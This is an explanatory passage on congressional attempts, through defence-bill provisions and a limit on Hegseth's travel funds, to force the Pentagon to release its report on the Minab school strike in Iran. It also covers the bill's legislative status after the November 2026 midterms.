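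In July 2026 more than two dozen senators demanded that the Pentagon release an unclassified version of its findings on Minab and a plan to prevent similar mistakes. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still under way, and said the same in October. But *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, cites officials who said the investigation had been almost complete for months. It also reports that investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the attack.

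The annual defence bill could force the Pentagon to disclose more. A provision in the House committee's version would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could avoid this deadline by not declaring the report complete, and the committee might not publish it. The Senate's draft would also seek the release of other investigations into civilian harm. Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, describes a Senate provision that would limit Hegseth's travel spending until the department releases certain information. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that this information includes the Minab investigation. The spending limit would give the department a reason not to delay.

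None of these provisions had become law by early December 2026. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the House narrowly passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war. Democrats won both chambers in November. London Business News' *‘Shield Trump, abandon Ukraine’* cites an NBC News report that Republicans then sought to remove the travel restriction. According to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, the bill was in final negotiations by early December, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill.

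If the provisions fail, the next Congress could try again. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. They could also require it to keep logs, because a mandatory report can't recover data that nobody saved.
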